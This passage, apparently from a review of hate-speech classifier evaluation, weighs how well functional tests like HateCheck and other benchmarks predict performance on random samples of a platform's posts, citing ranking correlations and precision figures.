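A low score on held-out groups or later posts means that the classifier performs poorly under that particular change, but it doesn't show that the same change will occur on a new site. A classifier with a high score may still fail on new material that differs in another way.

Failing a HateCheck functional test gives developers more specific information. If a classifier wrongly flags sentences like "No [group] deserves to die" but also catches real threats, its developers know what kind of training examples to add, though not how often the mistake will occur in practice. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that the classifier doesn't have that particular weakness.

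If a classifier performs badly on a large enough random sample of a site's posts, that is reason not to use it there, whatever the cause. A good result justifies using it there under the same rule, as long as the posts stay similar, but is only weak evidence of how it will perform on other sites.

### Whether the cheap tests predict the costly one

Di Bonaventura and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between their 20 models' rankings on HateCheck and on the dated Reddit posts, with a 90% interval from −0.59 to 0.13. Models that did better on HateCheck therefore did no better on Reddit, and possibly worse. Rankings on three other standard datasets had correlations with the Reddit rankings between −0.15 and −0.28. But 30–50% of the Reddit posts were hateful, unlike ordinary traffic, and several of the models flagged so little that nobody would consider using them.

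The results in HateDay are more encouraging. HateDay reports scores for four systems in each of six languages, on both HateCheck and random tweets. In every language, the system that scored highest on HateCheck also scored highest on the random tweets. But that system was Perspective in five of the six languages, so the six results provide little more evidence than a single language would.

HateCheck was much worse at predicting how well a system would do. Perspective's average precision was 0.95 in English and 0.97 in French on HateCheck, but 0.10 and 0.38 on random tweets. A cheap test might therefore help a platform choose between classifiers, but not judge whether the best one is good enough.

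A convincing study would run the quick test on at least 20 classifiers that someone might use, then test them on random samples from several sites, labelled under each site's rules. With 20 classifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The quick test should also predict the results better than measures that need no extra work, such as agreement between classifiers or a classifier's score on its own dataset, which Fortuna and colleagues found useful. Any formula combining such measures would also have to work on a site that wasn't used to choose it.
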